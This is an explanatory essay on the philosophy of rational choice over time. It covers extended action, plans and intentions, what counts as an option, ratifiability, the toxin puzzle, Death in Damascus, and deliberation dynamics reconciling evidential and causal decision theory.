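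Andreou offers a different account of how someone can be irrational at a moment. A woman who has just turned on the oven is making a cake, even if the kitchen burns down a minute later. Andreou suggests that someone could likewise be frittering away her life at a particular moment, and be irrational then. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is more like killing, which nobody has done unless somebody dies, so if she later reforms, she was never frittering her life away. Decision theorists gain little from Andreou's argument, because the action that is irrational at the moment still extends beyond it.

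Decision theorists can make more use of Andreou's complaint that "good enough" is too lax a standard. If the self-torturer would find setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great, it seems irrational to stop at 0. Andreou thinks she should end up in the best category available, which reintroduces a rough form of maximising. Andreou also discusses Tenenbaum's example of Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He spends 200 dollars on a ball and net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a 200-dollar DVD on fatherhood. Tenenbaum doesn't consider this irrational unless such changes of mind become ruinous. Andreou does, and a decision theorist can agree with her without ranking the two lives, because Larry could have had the same life and 200 dollars more.

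Decision theory has its clearest advantage when the agent is unsure of success. During the pandemic, Tenenbaum began arranging a trip to Rio de Janeiro and then realised that he might not be able to get there. In his view, he could then only be trying to travel to Rio, which is a different action from travelling there and has different sufficient means. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, objects that people who are really trying hold themselves to the standard of succeeding. Staying out all night is compatible with trying to complete a marathon the next day, but a rational runner goes to bed because she wants to finish.

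Mayr adds a case in which someone on her way to see Mary learns that Mary might not be in her office. Tenenbaum's theory allows the visitor to give up at once, even if Mary is probably there. Decision theory avoids this difficulty, because if seeing Mary is worth 100 and the chance of finding her falls from 1 to 0.9, the visit is still worth 90 and is probably still the best option. Tenenbaum says he hopes to develop this part of his theory further. He borrows from decision theory for ends such as wealth, where more is plainly better.

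### Do plans do work of their own?

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that people are planners, and that intentions about the future are subject to their own rational requirements. They should fit with each other and with the planner's beliefs, and she should not abandon them unless her view of the reasons for them changes. If, late on Wednesday night, a rival firm invites the woman to a job interview, Bratman would say she has a reason to decline that she didn't have on Tuesday, because the interview doesn't fit her plan.

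Tenenbaum thinks that intentions of this sort are unnecessary. On his view, she is already taking the job, in an action that happens to begin with a gap, and the interview is ruled out just as helping a friend move house is ruled out for the baker. He agrees with Bratman that preferences alone can't explain how people act over time, but he doubts that adding another momentary state of mind will help.

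In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero objects to this view with the example of a swimmer who intends to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that he must register online. Registration is about to close, but he has no intention of registering. He seems irrational already, although he has done nothing yet towards swimming in the race. Tenenbaum could say that the action has begun with a gap. Brunero replies that a gap needs something around it. If the swimmer never does anything about the race, the gap disappears, as the hole in a doughnut does when the doughnut is eaten.

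Tenenbaum answers that even turning down a party because of the race would count as a means. If the swimmer hasn't done even that, his fault may lie in his beliefs, since he believes both that he will swim and that he can't swim without registering. Brunero's own solution is to include intentions as well as actions among the starting points of a theory of rationality. Tenenbaum could accept this with little change to his theory, and it covers the case more directly. It also gives Wednesday night some importance of its own, but it doesn't help expected utility theory, which also has no term for intentions.

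Bratman applies his view to the self-torturer. Suppose she plans in advance to stop at setting 25. When she gets there, she expects that if she abandoned the plan she would slide all the way to setting 1,000, so she stops. Tenenbaum asks why she should believe this, when she could just as well stop at 26. Mayr defends Bratman by arguing that a serious risk of sliding is enough reason to keep to the plan, and that if she could trust herself to stop in time, she never needed a plan.

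Decision theorists can accept Mayr's defence without adding a special requirement to stick to plans. Suppose ending at setting 1,000 would be worse for her than stopping at 25, by the equivalent of more than 10 million dollars. Then even a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending there outweighs the next 100,000 dollars. The plan matters because breaking it is evidence that she would break the next one too.

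Paul suggests that the best way to keep a resolution may be to treat every lapse as a failure, even though a few lapses would do no harm, because people who allow themselves a few tend to take many more. Tenenbaum also recommends policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week, though he calls it a vice to need policies so strict that one can't enjoy a sunny day in March. He regards a policy as one more extended action, a view that fits some plans better than others. Paul imagines someone sitting on the couch who intends to walk to the library if Ivy is there, but has no idea where Ivy is. It would be a stretch to say that this person is already walking to the library.

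### Drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit was interested in people who, unlike the baker and the self-torturer, don't know what is at stake. Her paper *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In her small decisions, the person is indifferent between the options, as when taking one of several identical sweets. Her big decisions change the person who makes them.

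Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay *Opting* uses the word "opting" for a choice that transforms someone's beliefs and values and that she can't take back. She also remains aware of the life she rejected, and may go on measuring her actual life against it. Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved. An opter has to believe both that she has a genuine choice and that it will change her irrevocably. Someone who believes her life is about to change but feels she has no choice is converting. Ullmann-Margalit suspects Tolstoy was doing this when he went to live as a peasant. Someone who makes a choice without realising that it will transform her life is drifting.

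It is hard to say how anyone could opt rationally. *Big Decisions* mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had them. He had a child, became boring and was happy. His choice was wrong by his old values but right by his new ones, and a decision table allows only one set of utilities. The philosopher L. A. Paul later made such cases well known as "transformative choices". According to Oxford University Press (2021), she argues that on common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory, people may have no satisfactory reasons for making these choices.

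A drifter goes through the same kind of change without facing this problem. Suppose the woman had taken a three-month contract with the new firm instead of a permanent job. She renews it because the work is interesting, rents a flat nearby because the commute is long, and renews again because she has made friends. Twenty years later she cares about different things and can't imagine living anywhere else. Unlike the baker, she needn't have failed at anything, because she may never have had a goal that this life kept her from achieving. A decision tree could show every renewal as a square, with her reasons for each, but none of the squares would have "spend my life here" as a branch. She could not truthfully name a day when she chose that life.

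## Does an agent choose a decision or an action?

In a decision tree, each branch leaving a square is an option, and a theorist has to say what kind of thing an option is. The usual informal answer is that an agent's options are the acts she is able to perform. This answer is a problem because people can be wrong or unsure about what they are able to do.

In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz imagines Bob, who suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. It is, so Bob can turn on the light by pressing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives a probability of 0.8 to the button turning on the light, which has a utility of 10 for him, and 0.2 to it setting off an alarm, which has a utility of −100. Pressing the button has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0. But "turn on the light by pressing the button"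 has an expected utility of 10, because supposing that he does this rules out the alarm. If this counts as one of his options, he ought to press the button, even though he has good reason to leave it alone.

"Press the button" is a better description of Bob's option. But if he also doubts that his arm works, this description has the same fault. Some philosophers therefore treat the decision itself as the option.

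### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, is concerned with what people ought to do given their own beliefs, true or false. In this sense, someone who gives a friend rat poison, justifiably believing that it is a painkiller, does what she ought to do. Hedden wants this "ought" to guide people, to tell critics when to blame them, and to predict what rational people will do. He argues that it can do all this only if options meet three constraints:

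1. The agent is able to do the thing.
2. She believes that she is able to do it.
3. Any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back, so fording the creek is not one of her options. Now suppose Jane is confident, and a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires is at another creek that she can't ford. If fording were an option for Jane but not for her twin, the two ought to do different things, though neither could work out from what she knows which of them she is. Under the first constraint, fording is not an option for the twin, so under the third it is not an option for Jane either.

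Decisions seem to meet all three constraints. According to Bratman, people can make any decision that they don't believe would be ineffective. If so, what Jane can decide depends only on her beliefs, and her twin can make the same decisions. Hedden doesn't insist on Bratman's account, but he thinks any attractive alternative would have this result. He concludes that someone's options at a given time are exactly the decisions she can make then. Both women can decide to ford the creek, and what happens in the water is a consequence of that decision.

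The second constraint may be too weak. Someone might correctly believe that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon and still sensibly decline because she isn't certain she can. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, reports that Hedden has since dropped this constraint because agents can be uncertain in this way. Mullen (2018) proposes that options are typically decisions that the agent is certain she can make.

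Hedden thinks choosing is instantaneous or nearly so. On Wednesday night, the woman with the job offer can decide to send Thursday's email, but sending it isn't yet one of her options. On Thursday she has a new set of decisions to choose from. Hedden also denies that a sequence of actions can be rational or irrational, which is almost the reverse of Tenenbaum's theory. If a baker never turns off the radio, Hedden could criticise her only for what was wrong with her at some particular moment.

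Whether a theorist assesses the decision or the act can make a practical difference. In one of Hedden's examples, someone would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip it and spares people who oversleep. She thinks that if she misses church, it will probably be because her alarm failed. The act of staying at home therefore scores well, since it would probably go unpunished, but the decision to stay at home scores badly because she expects God to punish it. The act's score doesn't help her choose, because she can't decide to oversleep by accident.

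Hedden also discusses a professor who is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, declining would be second best, and accepting without writing it would be worst. The professor believes that if he accepts, he will put off the writing for ever. If his options are accepting and declining, he ought to decline. But he is also able to accept and write, and if that is an option, he ought to do it, and he can't do both. Hedden's solution is that the professor can't choose the writing now. He believes that any decision he makes now that involves accepting will end with no article, so he ought to decide to decline. Hedden allows that the professor may still be irrational for being weak-willed, or for believing on poor evidence that he is.

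### The angel, the imp and the bus

Koon argues that no account of options can satisfy both the first and third constraints. He imagines having some savings and three possible decisions: to invest the money, to spend it on lottery tickets, or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel is watching his brain and will redirect his thoughts if he is about to decide on the woodchipper. He has no wish to die and decides to buy the tickets, so the angel does nothing. But because of the angel, he could not have decided on the woodchipper, although his mind is just like that of someone who could have.

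Hedden had anticipated such watchers, which come from a 1969 paper by Frankfurt. He replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whose decision a watcher would block. Koon objects that he would then be excused for wasting his savings just because an angel was watching, even if it never intervened. Hedden later restricted the reply to watchers who would block the option that looks best, so Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would stop him from investing. Even then, it would plainly be irrational to jump into the woodchipper rather than buy the lottery tickets.

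Koon also gives a more general argument that doesn't involve a watcher. Any agent could have a duplicate in exactly the same mental state whom an unseen bus will kill a microsecond from now. Exercising any option, even just making a decision, takes longer than that, so the duplicate can't exercise any. By the first constraint, that agents must be able to exercise their options, she has none. By the third, that agents in the same mental state have the same options, nobody who shares her mental state has any either. Since everyone could have such a duplicate, nobody ever has any options. Koon gives up the third constraint rather than the first, because without the first, people could be obligated to do the impossible.

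This argument depends on the premise that nobody can decide in an instant. Hedden grants that people take time to meet the requirements of rationality, and says this makes them imperfectly rational. Koon replies that, if his own argument is right, they have no options at all, which is much worse. Hedden could restrict the theory to agents who live long enough to finish deciding. But that would mean giving up the idea that someone's state of mind is enough to fix what they ought to do, because whether they live that long can depend on whether a bus is coming. The same problem arises for Mele's momentary decisions if they take even a little time.

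In Koon's own account, options are bodily as well as mental. An option specifies what the agent will do, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty she consciously controls. She gets a new set of options as soon as she becomes able to change any part of that. Choosing therefore has no fixed duration, and how often she can choose depends on how quickly she can change her mind. On Thursday, the woman chooses a movement of her finger. If she is resolute and nothing interferes, a theorist can extend that option forward in time and say that she chose to send the email. Koon admits that this gives people more options than anyone could list, since setting off left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. He thinks Hedden's account has the same problem.

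### Options that describe nothing

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) argues that identifying options with decisions is promising but doesn't work as it stands. It uses an example from Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory. An experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and in effect chooses among thousands of settings of his joints. A decision to hit the target is compatible with nearly all of these settings, so it doesn't identify the one he chooses. A decision to set his joints in exactly this way would identify it, but he doesn't know what the setting is. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact setting, the theory would imply that he was irrational for failing to win it.

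Intentions and acts of will can have the same fault as "turn on the light". Suppose someone suspects that a demon will strike her down if it detects that she is about to decide to turn left. Intuitively, this gives her a reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would strike before she had decided, so supposing that she does decide to turn left, the probability that it strikes is zero. The calculation then leaves out the danger, as it left out Bob's alarm. Schwarz concedes that his account may not cover this case, and is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions.

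He develops that account with a robot that has a motor command, L, which usually moves it to the left. Schwarz gives this command a label, L*, and adds the label to the things the robot can assign probabilities to. Given L*, the robot might assign 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, it might change both numbers to 0.5. When the robot selects L*, it becomes certain of L* and sends the command. But L* doesn't describe the command or anything else, so the robot hasn't become certain of any fact about the world, not even about its own wiring. Schwarz calls such labels "virtual" options.

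He thinks that all rational choice fits this model. In people, a "control state" plays the role of the motor command. It is an internal state, not necessarily conscious, that beliefs and desires cause and that controls behaviour. Bob's option is then a label that, in his experience, goes with pressing things. Given that label, he is 0.8 confident that the light will come on and 0.2 confident that the alarm will, so the option scores −12, as it should.

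On this view, the agent chooses when the control state occurs, after the beliefs and desires have had their effect and before the hand moves. The marksman chooses again whenever he shifts his aim. But Schwarz assumes that beliefs and desires affect behaviour at a single point. He acknowledges that human movement appears to involve a hierarchy of control systems, but his model includes only the final commands. A theorist could instead apply the labels at a higher level, which would place the choice earlier.

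### Would she still do it?

Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that evidential decision theory sometimes recommends the wrong act. His response relied on the difference between deciding on an act and performing it. As Schwarz points out in *Back to ratificationism?*, deciding gives an agent new evidence, which a rational agent should take into account. In 1983 Jeffrey suggested choosing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an act, works out what she would then believe, and uses those beliefs to compare performing that act with performing each of the others. The act is ratifiable if none of the others would be better.

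For Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected values in dollars are:

| | Performs: one box | Performs: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Once she has decided on one box, she is 99 per cent confident that the million is there. Taking both boxes is then worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000 dollars, which is 1,000 more than taking one. She would now prefer to take both, so one-boxing fails the test. Since two-boxing passes, an evidential theorist who accepts the test agrees with the causal theorist.

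The table assumes that once she has decided, what she does is no further evidence about the money. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that this can fail if she isn't certain to do what she decided, and credits Bas van Fraassen with an illustrative story about a prisoner and his clone. In Newcomb's problem, it would fail if her hand could slip and the predictor had forecast the movement of her hand instead of her decision. Taking one box would then be excellent evidence that the million is there, whatever she had decided. Both rows would show 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so only one-boxing would pass.

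Skyrms gives the test a precise form that avoids this. An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B, where

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

The sum runs over states K that the agent can't influence. The probabilities come from supposing that she does A, and they stay the same when she considers doing B instead. On this definition, only two-boxing is ratifiable. But applying it requires already knowing what the agent can and can't influence, and Skyrms points out that someone who knows this can find the right act more simply by calculating causal expected utility.

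Sometimes no act is ratifiable. In an example of Halpern's, an extremely accurate predictor puts 1,000 dollars in a red box or a blue box, whichever it predicts the agent won't choose. Whichever box she decides on, she would then prefer the other. Choosing at random with equal chances is ratifiable, but only if there is no penalty for randomising and doing so isn't evidence about where the money is. In other cases, several acts are ratifiable. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" that arranges a reward of 1 if it predicts that the agent will do one act and 2 if it predicts that she will do the other. Both acts are ratifiable, though one brings twice the reward. Halpern doesn't think people must always choose ratifiable acts, and would accept some regret afterwards.

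Jeffrey's test requires a moment when the agent has finally decided but has not yet acted. On Price's reading of Aristotle, there is no such moment, because settling what to do is already the start of doing it. The word "finally" is also unclear. In Newcomb's problem, it is odd to say that an agent has finally decided on one box if she could still switch to both, but if she can't switch, it is too late for her to use the fact that both would pay more. The best reply is that she runs the test in advance, while only supposing that she has decided, so she can still use the result.

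### A million dollars for an intention

If options are decisions, someone could be paid for a decision alone. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she succeeds, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she is then free to change her mind and not drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

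She would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She can see this at midnight, so she expects not to drink it. She also can't plan to intend to drink it now and change her mind in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink it.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person will receive a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next day. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. Kavka says that if an intention were an inner performance or a command to oneself, she could watch the clock and perform it at midnight. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want,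 just as they can't believe whatever they want.

Hedden cites the puzzle in support of Bratman's account. The woman believes she wouldn't carry out a decision to drink the toxin, so that decision isn't among her options, however much it would pay. This keeps the theory from recommending something impossible. It also means what she can decide at midnight depends on what she expects to do the next afternoon. Hedden notes that Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed with Bratman. She thought a prisoner on the way to interrogation could decide not to betray her comrades even though she knew she would crack. But unlike the woman, who is able to drink the toxin but lacks a reason to, the prisoner has good reason to stay silent and lacks only the strength.

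Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah think that deliberation can produce an intention only through reasons for the act itself. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* objects that people sometimes form an intention for the sake of having formed it, and that this can be rational. Schwarz gives the example of someone who is anxious about a choice and makes a decision just to stop worrying. This example doesn't help the woman much, because peace of mind is a reason to settle the question either way, and the anxious person can still choose between the options on their merits. The billionaire pays only for an intention to drink the toxin, and there is no reason to drink it.

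David Gauthier argues that it can be rational both to intend to drink the toxin and to drink it. If the woman can't form the intention without then drinking, she does best to do both, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Mintoff (2022), in *How can intentions make actions rational*, counts this as a "commitment account", on which an intention can be a complete reason to act without depending on desire. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's argument, along with another that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. Kavka had already remarked that such a promise would help only people who never release themselves from one. MacIntosh (2022) argues that a theory could count both the intention and the act as rational only if the agent first changed her aims, for instance by caring more about keeping promises.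 That change might get the woman her million, but it looks much like the tricks the contract forbids, and MacIntosh thinks it also leads to contradictions.

Gauthier's answer resembles the case for one-boxing, because the people who would drink the toxin are the ones who get rich. But an evidential theorist can't use that reasoning to defend drinking. By the afternoon the woman has seen her bank balance, so drinking would give her no new evidence about the money. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent has to choose before she can look in the box.

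The difficulty in the toxin puzzle also arises in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor reads the woman's intention on Wednesday night and she takes the boxes on Thursday. On Wednesday, causal decision theory favours intending to take one box. But if she also follows causal decision theory on Thursday, she will take both. If she foresees this on Wednesday, then by Kavka's reasoning she can't intend to take only one. She can form that intention only if she expects to forgo 1,000 dollars the next day.

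## Can thinking about a choice change what it is best to choose?

In the toxin puzzle, what the woman can decide at midnight depends on what she expects to do the next day. In some other problems, what an agent expects to do also affects which option is best. The standard example is an old story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

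Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man will die if the book lists the city he is in tomorrow, and live if it lists the other one. He knows this, and that nothing he does now can change the book. But if he notices himself leaning towards Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Neither choice is ratifiable, because he would wish to switch as soon as he had settled on it, a problem philosophers call decision instability.

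### Where the thinking comes to rest

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses a version in which survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and travelling to Aleppo costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose that the predictions are perfect. Let p be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. Since the book is never wrong, p is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. The causal expected utilities are then:

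- Aleppo: 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p
- Damascus: 0(1 − p) + 10p = 10p

If he thinks he will probably stay, with p at 0.2, Aleppo scores 7 and Damascus 2. If p is 0.8, Aleppo scores 1 and Damascus 8. They tie at 4.5 when p is 0.45. In evidential decision theory, the scores don't depend on p. If he stays, he certainly dies, which scores 0. If he goes, he dies after paying for the journey, which scores −1, so staying is the better choice under this theory.

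Brian Skyrms, whose definition of ratifiability appeared above, modelled how a causal theorist's credences might change as he thinks. Skyrms's theory of deliberation dynamics starts from what the man currently expects to get out of the whole situation, the "status quo". This is the average of the two expected utilities, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to take each option:

SQ = p × U(Aleppo) + (1 − p) × U(Damascus)

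Let a be the amount by which Aleppo beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't, and let d be the same for Damascus. One of Skyrms's rules then gives the man's next credence that he will go to Aleppo:

new p = (k × p + a) / (k + a + d)

The constant k measures inertia. The larger it is, the less he changes his mind at each step.

If p starts at 0.2 and k is 10, the status quo is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3, so a is 4 and d is 0. The new p is (2 + 4)/14, or about 0.43. Aleppo is now worth 4.71 and Damascus 4.29, so Aleppo's lead has fallen from 5 to less than 0.5. The next two steps take p to 0.442 and 0.447. It keeps approaching 0.45, where it would stop changing because neither option would beat the status quo.

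With k = 1, the man overreacts. His credence jumps from 0.2 to 0.84, drops to 0.11, jumps to 0.87 and keeps swinging. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that oscillation can occur when beliefs change in discrete steps. In this problem, beliefs are certain to settle if they change continuously and always towards whatever currently looks better.

The resting point doesn't depend on the details of the rule, although the route to it does. Another of Skyrms's rules multiplies p by Aleppo's expected utility and divides the result by the status quo. Under that rule, the man's p moves from 0.2 to 0.47, then to 0.448, and settles at the same 0.45.

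In the standard model, the agent deliberates to find the option with the highest score, and then does it. Here, deliberation ends with the options tied and the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo at 0.45. He must still either go or stay, and since the expected utilities are equal, something else has to determine which he does.

### Should Mary shoot?

Philosophers disagree about this further step, and much of their debate is about a case that Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, not shooting is worth 0, and missing would be worth −10, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. She is a trained shot and doubts she will shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

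Mary begins by thinking that she probably won't shoot, so she probably doesn't have the lesion, so she would probably hit if she shot. Causal decision theory therefore favours shooting. Egan and the people he asked found shooting clearly irrational. Mary would be choosing an act she confidently expects to have the worse result.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a version with numbers. Thirty per cent of people like Mary have the lesion. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. With a 0.3 chance of having it, she values shooting at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But three-quarters of shooters have the lesion, so if she became certain that she would shoot, she would value shooting at −5. Only one in eight of those who refrain have it, so if she became certain that she would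 refrain, she would value shooting at 7.5. She values the two options equally when she thinks she has an even chance of having the lesion.

Armendt thinks Egan has confused two points in Mary's deliberation. Causal decision theory favours shooting given her initial beliefs. Once she takes into account that she is leaning towards shooting, and so expects to miss, it favours refraining. Egan finds a conflict because he compares the earlier recommendation with the later beliefs. His intuition also seems to come from following Mary's reasoning for only one step. If she went one step further, she would infer from her intention to refrain that she probably lacks the lesion, which again favours shooting.

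On Armendt's account, an agent should act on the beliefs she has when deliberation ends. If Mary has to act at once, she should shoot. If she has time for one step, she should refrain, and if she reaches the tie, she may do either. The account suits people who get tired or run out of time. It also implies that how fast someone revises her beliefs can affect what she ought to do. Suppose two men in Damascus both start with a credence of 0.2, one with k = 10 and the other with k = 1, and Death's deadline arrives after a single step. The first should go to Aleppo, because his credence is now 0.43, and the second should stay, because his is 0.84. Armendt can accept this, since the men have different beliefs by then.

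Joyce denies that the theory ever recommended shooting to Mary. Her current beliefs determine how she should evaluate her options, but she shouldn't act on that evaluation while she still has relevant evidence to take into account. At the start, she hasn't yet taken into account her preference for shooting, which is evidence that she has the lesion. Her reason for shooting is also self-defeating, because it depends on her being unlikely to shoot. She has used all the evidence only when the two acts are tied. She can then pick either one, roughly as people pick one of several identical tins.

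Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) adds the requirement that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. As Armendt reports the position, such a person is always at the resting point already, and the story of how she gets there is only a "crutch" for the imagination. On this view, acting with a credence of 0.45 in going to Aleppo is the same as performing a mixed act, a kind of lottery with a 45 per cent chance of Aleppo. Joyce rejects the ban on regret. Whatever Mary does, she will then have evidence that the other option was better, and Joyce sees nothing wrong with that when no act is ratifiable.

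Arntzenius's view gives the smallest role to deliberation as a process in time. That makes it tidy, but real agents need time to find the resting point, which can be very hard in problems with many options and uneven payoffs. Joyce agrees that it can be rational to stop early when thinking takes a lot of time or effort. Armendt concludes that the three accounts differ little in practice. Someone who recognises the pattern can follow the simple rule "just pick" and skip most of the reasoning.

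Two other proposals would change the agent's options. In 1986, Harper suggested that the man in Damascus toss a coin. But Death might punish people who do that, and the man could ignore the result. In *Intentions and instability* (2020), Bales argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. The idea that options are intentions is close to Hedden's view that they are decisions.

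### What does the 0.45 measure?

Schwarz notes in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that some philosophers take indecision to be just uncertainty about what one will do. Joyce thinks that the probability an agent gives to each option is a prediction while she deliberates, but that at the resting point it measures how strongly she is drawn to that option. She then believes that people with her motives choose Aleppo 45 per cent of the time, but not necessarily that she has a 45 per cent chance of choosing it herself.

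This matters for Mary, because her resting point in Joyce's version of the problem depends on how she learns from her own leanings. If she holds fixed how common the lesion is among shooters and among those who refrain, and treats her leaning as a new fact about herself, she comes to rest with a credence of 0.6 that she will shoot. If she instead holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, on the grounds that she is nobody special, she comes to rest at 0.4. Joyce prefers the second method and concludes that Mary should end up leaning towards refraining, though she may still do either. But he admits to having no principled argument against the first method, which leaves her leaning towards murder.

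Some problems have more than one resting point. Skyrms's nice demon, for instance, offers a reward of 1 for one act and 2 for another. Suppose that the agent gets the reward only if she does what the demon predicted, and that its predictions are perfect. If she starts out more than two-thirds confident that she will do the first act, that act has the higher expected utility, and each further step of deliberation makes her more confident that she will do it, so she ends up with the smaller reward. Schwarz asks whether all such resting points are acceptable, or only those that an agent could reach by a suitable process, or only the best ones, and prefers the last answer. On that answer, this agent's choice would be unacceptable, even though at every step she moved toward the act that then had the higher expected utility.

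Picking also creates a difficulty. Suppose the man rests at 0.45, picks Aleppo and starts to saddle the camel. His credence that he will go there rises towards 1, and Damascus becomes worth nearly 10. If he keeps revising his beliefs and evaluations, he will take the saddle off again. Joyce's defence of regret explains why going ahead needn't be irrational, but not what stops the man from changing his mind. The pick settles the matter only if he is committed to it, meaning that this new evidence no longer changes his choice. Skyrms's rule describes the thinking before a choice in great detail, but it has no term for this commitment, so the choice itself has to be explained by something else.

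### Does reflection bring the two theories together?

Evidential and causal theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem because taking one box is evidence that the million is there. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells argued that the choice stops being evidence for someone who knows her own beliefs and desires. Suppose that a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. To an observer, a woman's smoking is evidence that she has the gene. But if she already knows how much she wants to smoke, her smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene.

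Eells thought that Newcomb's problem works the same way. Whatever the predictor relied on can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, the probability of the million is the same whichever option she takes, and evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle", after an imaginary tickle in the little finger that would reveal whether the money was in the box.

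David Lewis replied that Eells had shown only that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem. Someone who can't quite tell how strong her own desires are can still face one, and decision theory ought to help her too.

Skyrms objected that an agent has to acquire this self-knowledge by deliberating, and may get stuck before she has it. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) reconstructs the argument. Let q be the agent's credence that she will take both boxes. Let the gap be the probability of the million given that she takes one box, minus its probability given that she takes both. Since 1,000 dollars is a thousandth of a million, taking one box has the higher evidential score whenever the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap is wide while she is undecided and shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

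Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q). At q = 0.5 it is 0.8, so taking one box looks far better and q falls. The gap narrows as q falls, until at about q = 0.0003 it is 0.001 and the options tie. If q fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and q would rise again. She therefore stays almost, but never completely, sure that she will take one box. She would settle on taking both boxes only if she had started out more than 99.97 per cent sure that she would.

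Eells answered that late in their deliberation, people feel pressure to act and avoid indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences, so Eells has produced a new decision theory instead of reconciling the old ones. It is also unclear why an agent in a hurry would take both boxes when, in the example, she is leaning overwhelmingly towards taking only one.

Huttegger's repair changes the assumption about the gap. An agent has to think to learn about her own motives, but she needn't become certain of what she will do. So Huttegger lets the gap shrink for as long as deliberation continues, whatever q is. When the agent reaches the tie at which Skyrms's agent gets stuck, she goes on examining her motives. The gap drops below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better than taking one, and q starts to climb. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but she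 ends up certain of taking both.

The repair fails if she thinks that the predictor understands how she chooses better than she does. Some connection between her act and the money then remains, however long she reflects. Huttegger calls this a failure of "integrity", because she believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing her choice. He regards such cases as special, but a very slight influence that she can't detect is enough to make her take one box. If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, reflection has to bring the accuracy that matters to her down from, say, 99 per cent to below 50.05 per cent before she will take both.

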